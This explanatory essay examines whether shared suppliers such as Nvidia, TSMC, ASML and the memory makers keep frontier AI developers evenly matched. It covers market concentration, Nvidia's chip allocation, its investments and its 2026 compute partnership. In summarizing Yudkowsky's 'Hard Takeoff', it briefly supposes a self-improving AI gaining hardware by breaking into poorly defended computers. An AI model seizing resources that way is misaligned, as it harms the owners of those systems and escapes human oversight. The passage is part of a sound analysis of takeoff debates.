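# Common chip, cloud and software suppliers as equalizers among AI developers

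## What AI developers buy, who sells it, and why a runaway lead was expected

Companies that train large AI models make only a small part of what they use. They rent or buy computing power, which comes from chips that other firms design, manufacture and assemble. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train the best or nearly the best models, compete hard but share many suppliers.

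An old worry about AI is that one developer might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. A developer's lead is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader's model can already do. Common suppliers might act as an equalizer, meaning something that shortens the lead by letting followers obtain what the leader has. They might also leave one firm able to decide who wins. Which has happened depends on the particular sellers and their contracts, and first of all on what they sell.

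### The supply chain behind one training run

Training is the stage in which computers adjust a model's billions of internal numbers, over weeks or months, until the model predicts its data well. The developer supplies the researchers, data and code. Training runs on thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, wired together in a data center. Many developers rent much of this equipment from hyperscalers or neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, that mainly rent out accelerators. Google is unusual in being both a developer and a cloud company.

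The cloud company gets its accelerators from a designer. Nvidia sells most of them, under the name GPUs. Google designs its own, called the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. All three send their designs to TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry (a company that makes chips for others), rather than manufacturing the chips themselves.

An AI accelerator combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other. Designers put the HBM right beside the processor, which would otherwise sit idle much of the time until data arrived. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM. TSMC also does nearly all of the advanced packaging, the separate step that joins processor and memory into one unit. Chipmakers in turn depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon.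 The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV machines.

A developer that moves from Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's data centers to TPUs in Google's changes its cloud provider and its chip designer, but it still depends on TSMC, ASML and the same few memory makers.

### Measuring how few the sellers are

Economists summarize how few firms hold a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. Take each seller's share, square it, and add up the squares:

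HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is a share written as a fraction, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

High-bandwidth memory has only three sellers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports a concentration index of 4,174 for this market and a leading share of about 57 percent. The other two sellers therefore have roughly 22 and 21 percent, since the index is the sum of the squared percentages (3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174). The market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal firms.

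Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, placed every layer of the chain on this scale, mostly using market figures for 2025. The last column below applies the division just described.

| Layer | Main sellers | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | about a dozen providers | 19% (largest) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
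| Accelerators | Nvidia | 86% | share only | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |

United States antitrust agencies treat a market with a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Models and cloud score below that threshold, and the chip layers score far above it. Akimitsu leaves small unnamed sellers out of the sum, so each score is a lower bound, and the packaging score is just 90 squared. By the same method, Nvidia's 86 percent share would give accelerators a score of about 7,400.

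These scores don't reliably rank market power. Akimitsu cautions that a large share may not let a firm raise prices if newcomers can enter easily or the buyer is powerful. The second exception matters here because the firms buying accelerators include some of the richest companies in the world. A firm can also win a large share by being better than its competitors.

Some of the figures are also proxies. The cloud score uses revenue from all cloud services in place of a count of AI computing capacity. The model score uses traffic from a single day in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests on to many companies' models, and it excludes traffic through the developers' own apps. Usage share also doesn't measure a lead, since a developer with a fifth of the traffic could be one month ahead of its rivals or twelve. The index doesn't cover contracts, ownership stakes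 or places in the queue, so two sellers with identical scores might treat a small customer quite differently.

How much a seller can hurt a buyer by raising prices depends partly on the input's share of the buyer's costs. Akimitsu uses the standard result that if an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's unit cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ percent. The research group Epoch AI, which Akimitsu cites, estimates that servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center. A developer paying 10 percent more for servers than its rivals would then pay about 6 percent more overall, which a company with rich backers could survive. A refusal to sell would be far worse, because the developer could not train a model without the chips, whatever it was willing to pay.

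### The forecast of a runaway lead

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the best-known version of the forecast in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the fifth chapter, he considers whether the front-runner in AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world.

The argument compares the length of the takeoff with the time separating the leading project from the next one. The takeoff is AI's rise from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, which Bostrom classes as fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries). For the gap between projects, he looked to earlier races for strategic technologies, such as nuclear weapons and rockets. The Soviet Union, for instance, tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

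If the takeoff is shorter than the gap between two projects, the first finishes its takeoff before the second starts. For example, a project with a six-month lead would complete a three-week takeoff more than five months before its follower began, but would still have two and a half years left in a three-year takeoff when the follower began. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and expected a single project to win unless the contenders had collaborated extensively beforehand.

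Narrowing leads therefore only partly weakens the argument, because cutting a lead from two years to three months makes no difference if the takeoff lasts a week.

Bostrom did consider forces that hold a leader back. Followers can catch up by copying the leader's ideas, but this may get harder once the gap is wide enough, because the leader may have moved on to technology that the followers cannot yet absorb. That discussion is mainly about ideas. Bostrom discusses purchased hardware in the preceding chapter, observing that more money buys more computers and that cloud services spare a project the wait for delivery, though a secretive project might prefer its own machines. He treats bought inputs there as a way for a project to grow quickly, and hardly as something that keeps rivals level.

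Economists expected a milder outcome, for different reasons. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a great deal, but each additional use costs very little, so the firm with the most users has the lowest average cost. They listed computing power among the scarce inputs that keep newcomers out. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. No monopoly had emerged by July 2026, at least according to Akimitsu's usage figures, in which the largest provider has a 19 percent share.

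### What Hanson and Yudkowsky said about bought inputs

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea of a runaway project well before Bostrom's book, in a long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an e-book from 2013, collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, huge gain in ability, and they disagreed about whether it could happen inside one project without the rest of the world advancing too.

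In *Engelbart as UberTool?*, Hanson (2008) offered Douglas Engelbart's team as a test case. In 1968 the team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help the team build better tools, the loop that the AI forecast relies on. The team had a head start of many years, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. In Hanson's view, useful tools need thousands of small insights, which no small team can supply alone and which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

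Yudkowsky accepted the failure, and his explanation comes close to a theory of shared suppliers. If a group creates 1 percent of the progress it uses and gets the other 99 percent from outside, a 50 percent improvement in its own methods adds only half a percent to its overall pace. In a follow-up post, *Total Nano Domination*, he named the suppliers. Someone in Engelbart's position still has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from the power company, and a private chip factory as good as Intel's would cost a fortune. Worse, the team cannot apply its improvements to a factory that somebody else runs.

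Both men agreed that relying on bought inputs ties a project's pace to everyone else's, but they disagreed about whether an AI project would continue to need them. Yudkowsky's example of a project that wouldn't was a nanotechnology factory that could copy itself from raw matter and so would contain its whole supply chain. Races between such projects would be far less stable, because an improvement could go into production the same day. He expected the feedback to be even stronger and faster with AI.

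Yudkowsky's posts also describe purchased computing as a way for the leader to pull further ahead. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that runs on a thousand processors and is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then gets vastly more hardware. It might break into poorly defended computers, or it might lawfully find work so profitable that half of its rented machines earn enough to pay for all of them. Yudkowsky argued that this increase in hardware alone could push the AI into runaway growth. In the rental scenario, a cloud company that rents to anyone makes the leader's rapid advance possible.

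Hanson came closest to the equalizer idea in *Friendliness Factors*, which lists factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. One is interdependence. When firms need inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers share in its gains, which narrows the gap between competitors. Another is shared standards, which make it easier to understand and copy whatever leaks from a competitor. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input.

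In *Dreams of Autarky* Hanson went further and called the idea of a self-sufficient project a bias of futurists, who keep imagining small independent tribes in a world that is growing more interdependent. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that automation would increase. Hanson replied that automation need not concentrate production in one group, since each group might automate its own specialty and ship parts to the others. The accelerator industry of 2026 fits that description fairly well.

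Their last disagreement over inputs was about whether AIs could share knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that AIs of different designs would be unable to trade what they had learned, so improvements would stay where they arose. Hanson answered in *Shared AI Wins* that commercial software converges on standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share. Chips were a side issue for both of them in 2008, and Intel appears in the argument alongside the electric company as another supplier to pay.

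*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a later model, in which projects each make discoveries at their own rate and then publish or hoard them. Every project can use its own hoard and everything public. The project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even when the others together discover more, and its lead over the runner-up grows with time. Kokotajlo used this kind of reasoning to sketch leads of 0.3 to 3 years, but later added a note that the original argument had made a big mistake, so the model is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast. Whatever a supplier sells to everyone is in effect part of the public pool, so it gives no project an advantage, and the gap depends on what each project keeps to itself.

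### The equalizer claim and the opposite possibility

The equalizer claim is that a supplier with many customers sells all of them the same generation of tools, so even a leader that outspends its rivals cannot get exclusive use of those tools.

Suppose a leader spends $20 billion on accelerators and a follower spends $10 billion. If a new chip does twice as much work per dollar, both can buy twice as much computing power, and the leader still has double the follower's. If the leader had invented the chip and kept it to itself, it would have four times as much. A common supplier therefore removes one way for a lead to compound. The leader still has a larger budget and may have better algorithms that it keeps private, and either could sustain its lead without better chips.

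The claim also assumes that every developer can buy from the common suppliers. When chips are scarce, money alone does not determine who gets them. The supplier has to allocate them, deciding who receives how many and when. A follower whose order arrives a year late is working with year-old tools.

A shared supplier could also be used to favor one developer over others. Economists call the harmful version foreclosure, which means using control of an input to deny it to a competitor or to supply it on worse terms. In the textbook case, the supplier competes with its own customers, as Google does when it rents computing power to another frontier developer. A developer in a dispute with one cloud company can switch to another, but a chip designer has almost no alternative to the firm that does 90 percent of advanced packaging.

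The same high score can therefore describe a supplier that keeps all its customers evenly matched or a supplier that could ruin one of them. The seller's incentive separates the two. A seller that helps one customer dominate may end up with a single, very powerful buyer, so it has a good commercial reason to keep several in business. That reason is weaker if the seller owns part of the likely winner. Hanson's 2008 list also included cross-ownership, and he remarked that firms holding big shares in each other "may mind less if others win."

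## How Nvidia divided scarce chips among rival developers

For most of the time since early 2023, Nvidia's customers have wanted more accelerators than the company could deliver. In February 2024, Nvidia reported that quarterly revenue had more than tripled in a year, to $22 billion. On the earnings call, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to tell investors how the company chose among customers. "We allocate fairly," he said, adding that Nvidia tried "to avoid allocating unnecessarily." Huang needed customers to believe this because, as Robison (2024) explained in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, buyers who suspect favoritism may order more chips than they need or turn to a competitor such as AMD.

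That September, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that deliveries were "really emotional" for customers, because they directly affected revenue and competitiveness, and that the situation was "really tense." According to Fortune, customers saw every chip they received as one that a rival didn't get. Four customers accounted for nearly half of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter before the conference. One buyer, Elon Musk, had already moved chips intended for his carmaker Tesla to his AI company xAI, so even a fair division among customers didn't determine which AI project would use the chips.

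### The rule Huang set out in 2026

In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, asked whether Nvidia deliberately spread its scarce chips among neoclouds. Huang rejected the premise and described a queue:

1. Nvidia and the customer work out a forecast of what the customer will need, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build.
2. The customer places a purchase order. Until then it has no place in line, however much the two companies have talked.
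3. Nvidia fills orders first in, first out.
4. If the customer's data center isn't ready, or lacks some component, Nvidia may serve another customer first.
5. The customer pays the price that Nvidia quoted, even if demand has soared since.

Huang said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder. He called auctions a bad business practice and said he would rather be dependable. He justified the fourth step as a way to keep Nvidia's output moving. He also denied a popular story that Musk and Larry Ellison, co-founder of the cloud company Oracle, had begged him for GPUs over dinner. He said the dinner did happen, but they only had to place an order.

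The fourth step leaves Nvidia a lot of discretion. Huang said it "might" serve someone else first, so Nvidia decides when a data center is ready enough and how long a delay must be before a customer loses its turn. He also mentioned no limit on the size of an order. A customer could order a single graphics card or $100 billion of equipment, he said, and a very large early order could use up most of a quarter's supply.

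### Three buyers and sixty racks

An invented example shows who gains under each rule. Nvidia has 60 racks of accelerators to sell this quarter, at a quoted price of $3 million each. Three developers want 100 racks between them:

- A wealthy developer wants 50 racks and would pay up to $6 million for each.
- A mid-sized developer wants 30 and would pay up to $4 million.
- A small developer wants 20 and would pay up to $3.5 million.

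The small developer ordered first, the mid-sized one second and the wealthy one last. The small developer's data center will have no electricity until next quarter.

| Rule | Wealthy | Mid-sized | Small | Price per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 50 | 10 | 0 | $4 million |
| Queue | 10 | 30 | 20 | $3 million |
| Queue with readiness condition | 30 | 30 | 0 | $3 million |

In the auction, the wealthy developer outbids the others for everything it wants. The mid-sized developer takes what remains, and both pay the most that the mid-sized developer is willing to pay. In the plain queue, the small developer does best because it ordered first. Under the readiness condition, the small developer's 20 racks go to the wealthy developer, which was next in line with an unfilled order. The small developer gets its chips three months later, a delay that adds directly to the lead it is trying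 to close.

The result depends heavily on who orders first. Suppose the wealthy developer had ordered first, followed by the small one and then the mid-sized one. With the readiness condition, the wealthy developer would get 50 racks, the mid-sized one 10 and the small one none. This is the same split as in the auction, but the wealthy developer would pay $50 million less. A queue protects poorer developers only if they can commit early and have somewhere to put the chips, and both take money.

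But a rule that favors whoever can install the chips soonest can help a newcomer that builds quickly, such as xAI, even if its rivals have been customers for longer. According to Fortune, xAI had 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, running in a single cluster after only three months of work.

In the example, Nvidia gives up $60 million by charging $3 million per rack instead of $4 million. The buyers who get the racks save that money, so a place in line is worth $1 million per rack. Buyers therefore have a reason to order early and to order too much, as Robison warned. The readiness condition limits this, since a developer can't hold its place indefinitely if it can't run the chips.

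### The first H100s

The record from 2023 fits Huang's description poorly. The blog post *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), which circulated widely that August, estimated that companies outside China wanted about 432,000 H100s, worth roughly $15 billion. The post calls its figures guesses and says they count some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for its tenant. It concluded that the allocation of H100s depended on whom Nvidia preferred. It also said that Nvidia was raising prices somewhat, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that it doesn't change prices when demand rises.

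CoreWeave, then a young company, secured about as many H100s as companies many times its size. The post put its bookings at 35,000 to 40,000, when Google's cloud had about 25,000 and Microsoft's probably had between 10,000 and 40,000. These numbers aren't quite comparable, because CoreWeave's chips were on order and not yet running.

According to the technology news site The Information, Nvidia's biggest customers, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, were designing their own AI chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia. Nvidia responded by giving its latest GPUs to two small cloud companies with no such plans, while the three giants had limited access. Analytics India Magazine named the two as CoreWeave and Lambda. Futuriom's *Startup Profile* (2023) gave the same explanation for CoreWeave's special treatment. It also reported that CoreWeave had borrowed $2.3 billion with H100s as collateral, so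 an early allocation helped the company raise money as well as serve customers.

None of this proves that Nvidia let anyone jump the queue. CoreWeave may have ordered early, and its order dates are private. Huang was also describing Nvidia's practice in 2026, which may differ from its practice three years earlier. But in the same interview he said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support, and that Nebius and Nscale, two other neoclouds, would not be where they are. When Patel asked how that fitted with the denial, Huang answered that the companies already had a business plan and expertise when they came to Nvidia for help, and that Nvidia invested where they needed money to get started. He said Nvidia tries not to pick winners, and that when it backs one developer of AI models it backs them all.

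Nvidia's investments may affect who gets chips first. Money from Nvidia lets a neocloud order chips and finish its data center sooner, so it moves up the queue even if Nvidia strictly follows its allocation rules.

Holmes and Gardizy reported in *Nvidia Muscles Into Cloud Services Rankling AWS* that in 2022 Nvidia asked the large cloud companies to let it lease Nvidia-powered servers in their data centers and rent them to AI developers, in competition with them. Nvidia's bargaining position improved after ChatGPT appeared that November, because the cloud companies could not keep up with demand and needed Nvidia's forthcoming H100 chip. Microsoft, Google and Oracle agreed to the plan, but Amazon refused.

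An analyst in ITPro's *Will Nvidia's AI dominance shake up the public cloud 'big three'?* said that Nvidia was using H100s as leverage, with the first shipments going to Microsoft, Google and smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda, while Amazon was the exception because it wouldn't cooperate. If that is right, Nvidia's worry about customers designing their own chips can't fully explain the order of shipments, since Google had been designing AI chips for years and was still among the first to be supplied. Whether a company agreed to Nvidia's cloud plan fits the pattern better. But this is one analyst's reading, and Holmes and Gardizy describe the H100 as a source of leverage without saying that Nvidia threatened to withhold it.

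Both episodes concern cloud companies, so their effect on frontier developers was indirect. A developer could rent from whichever cloud had chips, and chips that Nvidia steered away from one cloud could still reach that cloud's customers. For example, an anonymous source in *Nvidia H100 GPUs* described a deal between Microsoft and CoreWeave as a way for Microsoft to add GPUs, at a time when OpenAI was using most of Microsoft's capacity. OpenAI may therefore have gained from Nvidia's favorable treatment of CoreWeave. The startup Inflection, which was training its own large models, rented from both Microsoft and CoreWeave.

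Nvidia favored small cloud providers, which probably gave developers more places to rent chips. This supports the claim that common suppliers act as equalizers, although Nvidia seems to have done it mainly to avoid depending on three customers that wanted to replace it.

### Customer lists and chips that Nvidia can take back

Newer reports describe Huang supervising chip allocation more closely than his queue would seem to need. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, from November 2026, says that he has always closely watched how the company divides chips among its cloud customers, and that this task will probably become more important as worries grow about a glut in 2027.

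*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes The Information's reporting that a neocloud must tell Nvidia who its customers are and how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia can also reportedly take the chips back if the data center meant to house them falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

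The second requirement is a stricter version of Huang's fourth step. The evidence that Nvidia favors buyers who can deploy soonest is thin and consists mainly of Huang's own account and this second-hand summary. But the practice would make commercial sense, because a buyer with chips sitting in a warehouse is unlikely to order more until it has used them.

The customer lists could matter more for competition among developers. A company that sells chips to a neocloud doesn't normally need to know who rents them. With a list, Nvidia can see which developer each batch will serve and could delay one developer's capacity at several clouds at once. There are no reports that Nvidia has done this, and Faisal links the lists to a new American rule on renting chips to Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, reports that some distributors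 go further than the rule and refuse to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to such firms.

If allocation depends on the chief executive's judgment, it also depends on who holds that job. Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 and was reinstated less than two weeks later, according to ABC News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). A first-in, first-out queue would survive a change of chief executive more easily than personal oversight would.

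### From a shortage to unsold servers

In late August 2026 Nvidia said that its suppliers could not keep up. Customers' forecasts implied that its revenue would double in 2027, but Nvidia expected growth of only about 70 percent, chiefly because memory chips were scarce. That September, Martin (2026) estimated in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that unmet demand was more than $100 billion. Analysts expected revenue of roughly $411 billion in the current fiscal year, so the gap of 30 percentage points equals about $123 billion, which is consistent with Martin's estimate. Some buyers were waiting as long as a year for their systems.

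That estimate relies on what customers said they would want, and during a shortage they have good reason to exaggerate. Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them* describes something similar after the first H100 shortage, when companies resold chips or cut orders because idle stock was expensive to keep. Companies training their own large models, such as OpenAI, were still short of chips.

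By late November 2026 the market had loosened again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply." *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Cailianshe (财联社), summarized the findings. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent within weeks. New American export controls had left extra chips in the United States, at least for a while. More expensive financing and delays in building data centers had also cooled demand, so some of the chips were surplus only because their buyers had nowhere to put them.

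Frontier developers contributed to the change. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease with Musk's SpaceX for about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip. SpaceX offered the chips to new tenants for about $5 per chip per hour, below the market rate of $6.53. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups had rented more servers than they could use (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

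Other prices make the surplus look smaller. Parekh notes that rents for the B200, a newer chip, had risen 48 percent since late August even after their recent decline. Rents for the H100, an older chip, were up nearly 60 percent over the year, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) in the newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報). The newspaper adds that tighter credit may explain the rise. Companies that can't borrow enough to buy new chips may be renting old ones. In that case, high H100 rents don't necessarily mean that the newest chips are scarce.

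### Favors in a loose market

A supplier does a customer a favor by providing something the customer couldn't get elsewhere at the same price and time. In the example with 60 racks, Nvidia could move the small developer in or out of the quarter's deliveries by changing its place in line or overlooking its unfinished data center. If Nvidia had 110 racks, all three developers could get everything they ordered under any allocation rule. No developer would need to bid above $3 million, and being first in line would have no value.

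Nvidia's refusal to sell to a developer also does less harm than it did in 2023, when that developer might have found every large cloud full. In late November 2026 it could rent Anthropic's old H200s from SpaceX, or take over servers that another startup no longer wanted. Nvidia has little control over chips once someone else owns them, unless its contract lets it take them back, so any chip it has sold could end up supplying a developer it would rather not serve.

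This weakening is partial, because frontier developers need large clusters of the newest chips. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12. Musk confirmed the cut but said prices were still rising for the large clusters used to train big models. He has an interest in saying so, because his company rents out the chips. If he is right, the surplus mostly helps companies that need a few hundred chips, and Nvidia keeps much of its influence over the few developers competing for the lead.

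Each new generation of chips also starts out scarce, so Nvidia will probably still be able to choose who gets the first deliveries. When chips are plentiful, many neoclouds have more trouble finding tenants and lenders than getting chips. Nvidia can help with that too, by investing in a neocloud or promising to rent any capacity the neocloud can't fill.

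## Nvidia as shareholder and guarantor of its own customers

Nvidia owns shares in many of the companies that buy or rent its chips, and it has promised to cover some of their costs if they can't find enough business. These ties grew quickly after September 2025, when Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

OpenAI was to build data centers with at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia hardware, about as much power as New York City draws at its peak. According to Techzine's *Nvidia remains loyal to customers despite $100B deal with OpenAI*, Nvidia would buy OpenAI shares, paying the first $10 billion when the companies signed a contract and more as each new gigawatt started running.

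In December 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia and OpenAI had still not signed their $100 billion deal, according to Fortune's *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal* (2025). Three months later, Huang told an investors' conference that investing $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public and would then no longer need such investors. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026) put Nvidia's actual investment at $30 billion.

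Nvidia also invested in OpenAI's competitors. Its reported investment in Anthropic was up to $10 billion when Patel interviewed Huang in April 2026. The technology writer M.G. Siegler lists xAI and two smaller model developers, Mistral and Cohere, among Nvidia's other holdings, and puts its stake in CoreWeave at around 7 percent.

An investment in a customer can work like a discount. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on Nvidia chips. At a 70 percent profit margin, Nvidia spends $3 billion to supply those chips, so it gets $10 billion of shares for $3 billion. Nvidia loses this advantage during a shortage, because it could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash.

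### The worry about OpenAI and Huang's reply

The September 2025 announcement alarmed some antitrust lawyers. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a professor at Vanderbilt Law School, told Reuters that Nvidia and OpenAI now had a financial interest in each other's success. She thought this gave Nvidia a reason to refuse chips to OpenAI's competitors or sell to them on worse terms. Nvidia's spokesperson responded that the company would "continue to make every customer a top priority", whether or not it owned a stake in them.

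In the interview with Patel, Huang said his policy is to back every leading model developer because picking winners isn't Nvidia's job and Nvidia would probably be bad at it. About 60 companies were making 3D graphics chips when Nvidia started, and only Nvidia survived, even though its first design was so wrong that any sensible judge would have expected it to fail.

Huang also had a commercial reason for investing. He said he had failed to understand early on that a company like Anthropic needed billions of dollars from its suppliers, because venture capitalists would never put in that much. Google and Amazon supplied the money, and Anthropic used their chips. Huang called the failure his mistake and said he wouldn't repeat it.

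The policy treats developers more evenly than a single large bet would, but not equally. OpenAI received about three times as much as Anthropic. A smaller developer unknown to Nvidia gets nothing and has to raise the money for its chips elsewhere. Nvidia also hasn't published a rule for deciding which developers count as leading.

### From shares to guarantees

Nvidia can also support a customer with a backstop, which requires no money upfront. In September 2025 it promised to pay for up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's capacity if CoreWeave couldn't rent it to others. Lenders who doubt that CoreWeave will find enough customers can then count on Nvidia's money, so CoreWeave can borrow more and at lower interest rates.

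In April 2026 Huang told Patel that Nvidia didn't want to be in the financing business. But by August it had offered to let startups defer payment for computing power and had set up a $500 billion financing platform with six large financial institutions, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026). The newsletter AsiaAI.FYI's *Nvidia's Revolving Finance Risk* (2026), which draws on Taiwanese reporting, put Nvidia's guarantees for its partners at $105 billion that month, including guarantees for OpenAI's data centers. If that figure is right, the guarantees exceeded the $96.2 billion Nvidia took in during the preceding quarter.

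Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI give it a reason to keep OpenAI solvent but hardly any reason to help it beat Anthropic, because a guarantor pays only if the company fails and, unlike a shareholder, does not gain as the company becomes more valuable. The guarantees could still distort Nvidia's choices if OpenAI were in serious trouble, since Nvidia might then send it scarce chips to avoid paying OpenAI's bills.

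### The program of July 2026

Nvidia's AI Compute Partnership, announced on July 1, 2026, is the best evidence that a supplier has deliberately steered AI computing power. Nvidia aimed the program at cloud companies that, unlike the hyperscalers, couldn't raise enough capital to buy its chips outright.

The arrangement works as follows:

1. The cloud company buys accelerators from Nvidia.
2. Nvidia promises to rent any of the resulting capacity that the cloud company can't sell to others.
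3. Nvidia receives a share of what the cloud company earns from the chips.

Nvidia has never disclosed its percentage of outside tenants' payments, so the figures in this example are invented. A neocloud could earn $1 billion a year by renting out all its chips. Nvidia takes 10 percent of what outside tenants pay and rents any unsold capacity itself at 70 percent of the normal price.

| Share rented to outside tenants | Outside tenants pay | Nvidia takes | Nvidia pays for unsold capacity | Neocloud keeps |
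|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000m | $100m | $0 | $900m |
| 60% | $600m | $60m | $280m | $820m |
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $700m | $700m |

Without the program, the neocloud's income could be anywhere from nothing to $1 billion a year. The program takes $100 million of that in a good year, but gives the neocloud a guaranteed minimum income of $700 million that it can show its bank. Nvidia, which has already profited from selling the chips, earns up to $100 million a year if the tenants stay and loses up to $700 million if they all leave, so it has a strong interest in who the tenants are.

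*NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model* (Sweezy, 2026) described the two deals Nvidia announced at the start of the program as tying chip sales to long-term cloud earnings. The Australian company Sharon AI signed up for as many as 40,000 GB300 chips, which are part of the Blackwell generation, and Firmus took commitments for up to 170,000. Together they would have about 210,000 accelerators, twice as many as the H100 cluster that made xAI a serious competitor, and of a newer kind. By late August Nvidia had committed $36 billion under the program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*.

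Firmus expected customers to commit to spending $25 billion to $30 billion over the first six years. Spread over 170,000 chips running continuously, that is only about $3 per chip per hour, less than half the market rent that SpaceX was undercutting with its older H200s in November. So either Firmus agreed to low prices or the commitments covered only part of its capacity, and a bank would want a guarantee in either case.

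### Approved tenants and the reported pause

Nvidia attached conditions to the money. It told some of the cloud companies that they could rent the chips only to customers Nvidia had approved, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Deborah Sophia of Reuters summarized on August 27. It also told them it would prefer the capacity to go to several small AI firms rather than one large customer. Some potential partners resented how much control Nvidia wanted.

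This is steering in a fairly strict sense, because Nvidia also wanted a say in who the tenants would be and preferred a certain kind. In the ordinary queue, Nvidia decides which buyer to serve next, and the buyer then rents to whomever it likes.

This preference spread computing power among more firms. Nvidia would have been reluctant to let one large developer take over a whole site, but several startups could have shared it. This supports the equalizer claim more directly than Nvidia's treatment of CoreWeave does, because the beneficiaries were AI firms. But most of these small firms were too far behind to affect the leader's advantage. A startup renting 5,000 chips is a long way from matching OpenAI, while a frontier developer two months behind might have needed the whole site to catch up.

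Nvidia has not explained the preference. It may have wanted to avoid depending on a few powerful buyers, as it seems to have done when it favored small clouds in 2023. It may also have wanted to limit its own risk, because the backstop would cover the entire site if a single tenant left, whereas ten tenants are unlikely to leave at once. But startups go bankrupt more often than large developers, so a guarantor worried only about losses might well have preferred a single strong tenant.

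Whatever the motive, Nvidia could use an approval rule, or the customer lists it reportedly demands from neoclouds, against a single developer, and that developer might never learn why nobody would rent to it.

The Journal also reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals in the third week of August. Employees had expressed concern that the program could attract antitrust scrutiny and, according to Sophia, had raised that concern with current and prospective customers. Nvidia was considering whether to change the program's terms or merge it with another program.

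Nvidia disputed the report. Its spokesperson said the model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware treated this as a denial, while The Next Web pointed out that Nvidia hadn't confirmed a pause and had left itself room to revise the terms. Both the report and Nvidia's statement could be true, because a program can remain in place while some of its deals are on hold. The statement also didn't address the reported limits on tenants. Neither Sharon AI nor Firmus had said by then whether the pause affected its own agreement.

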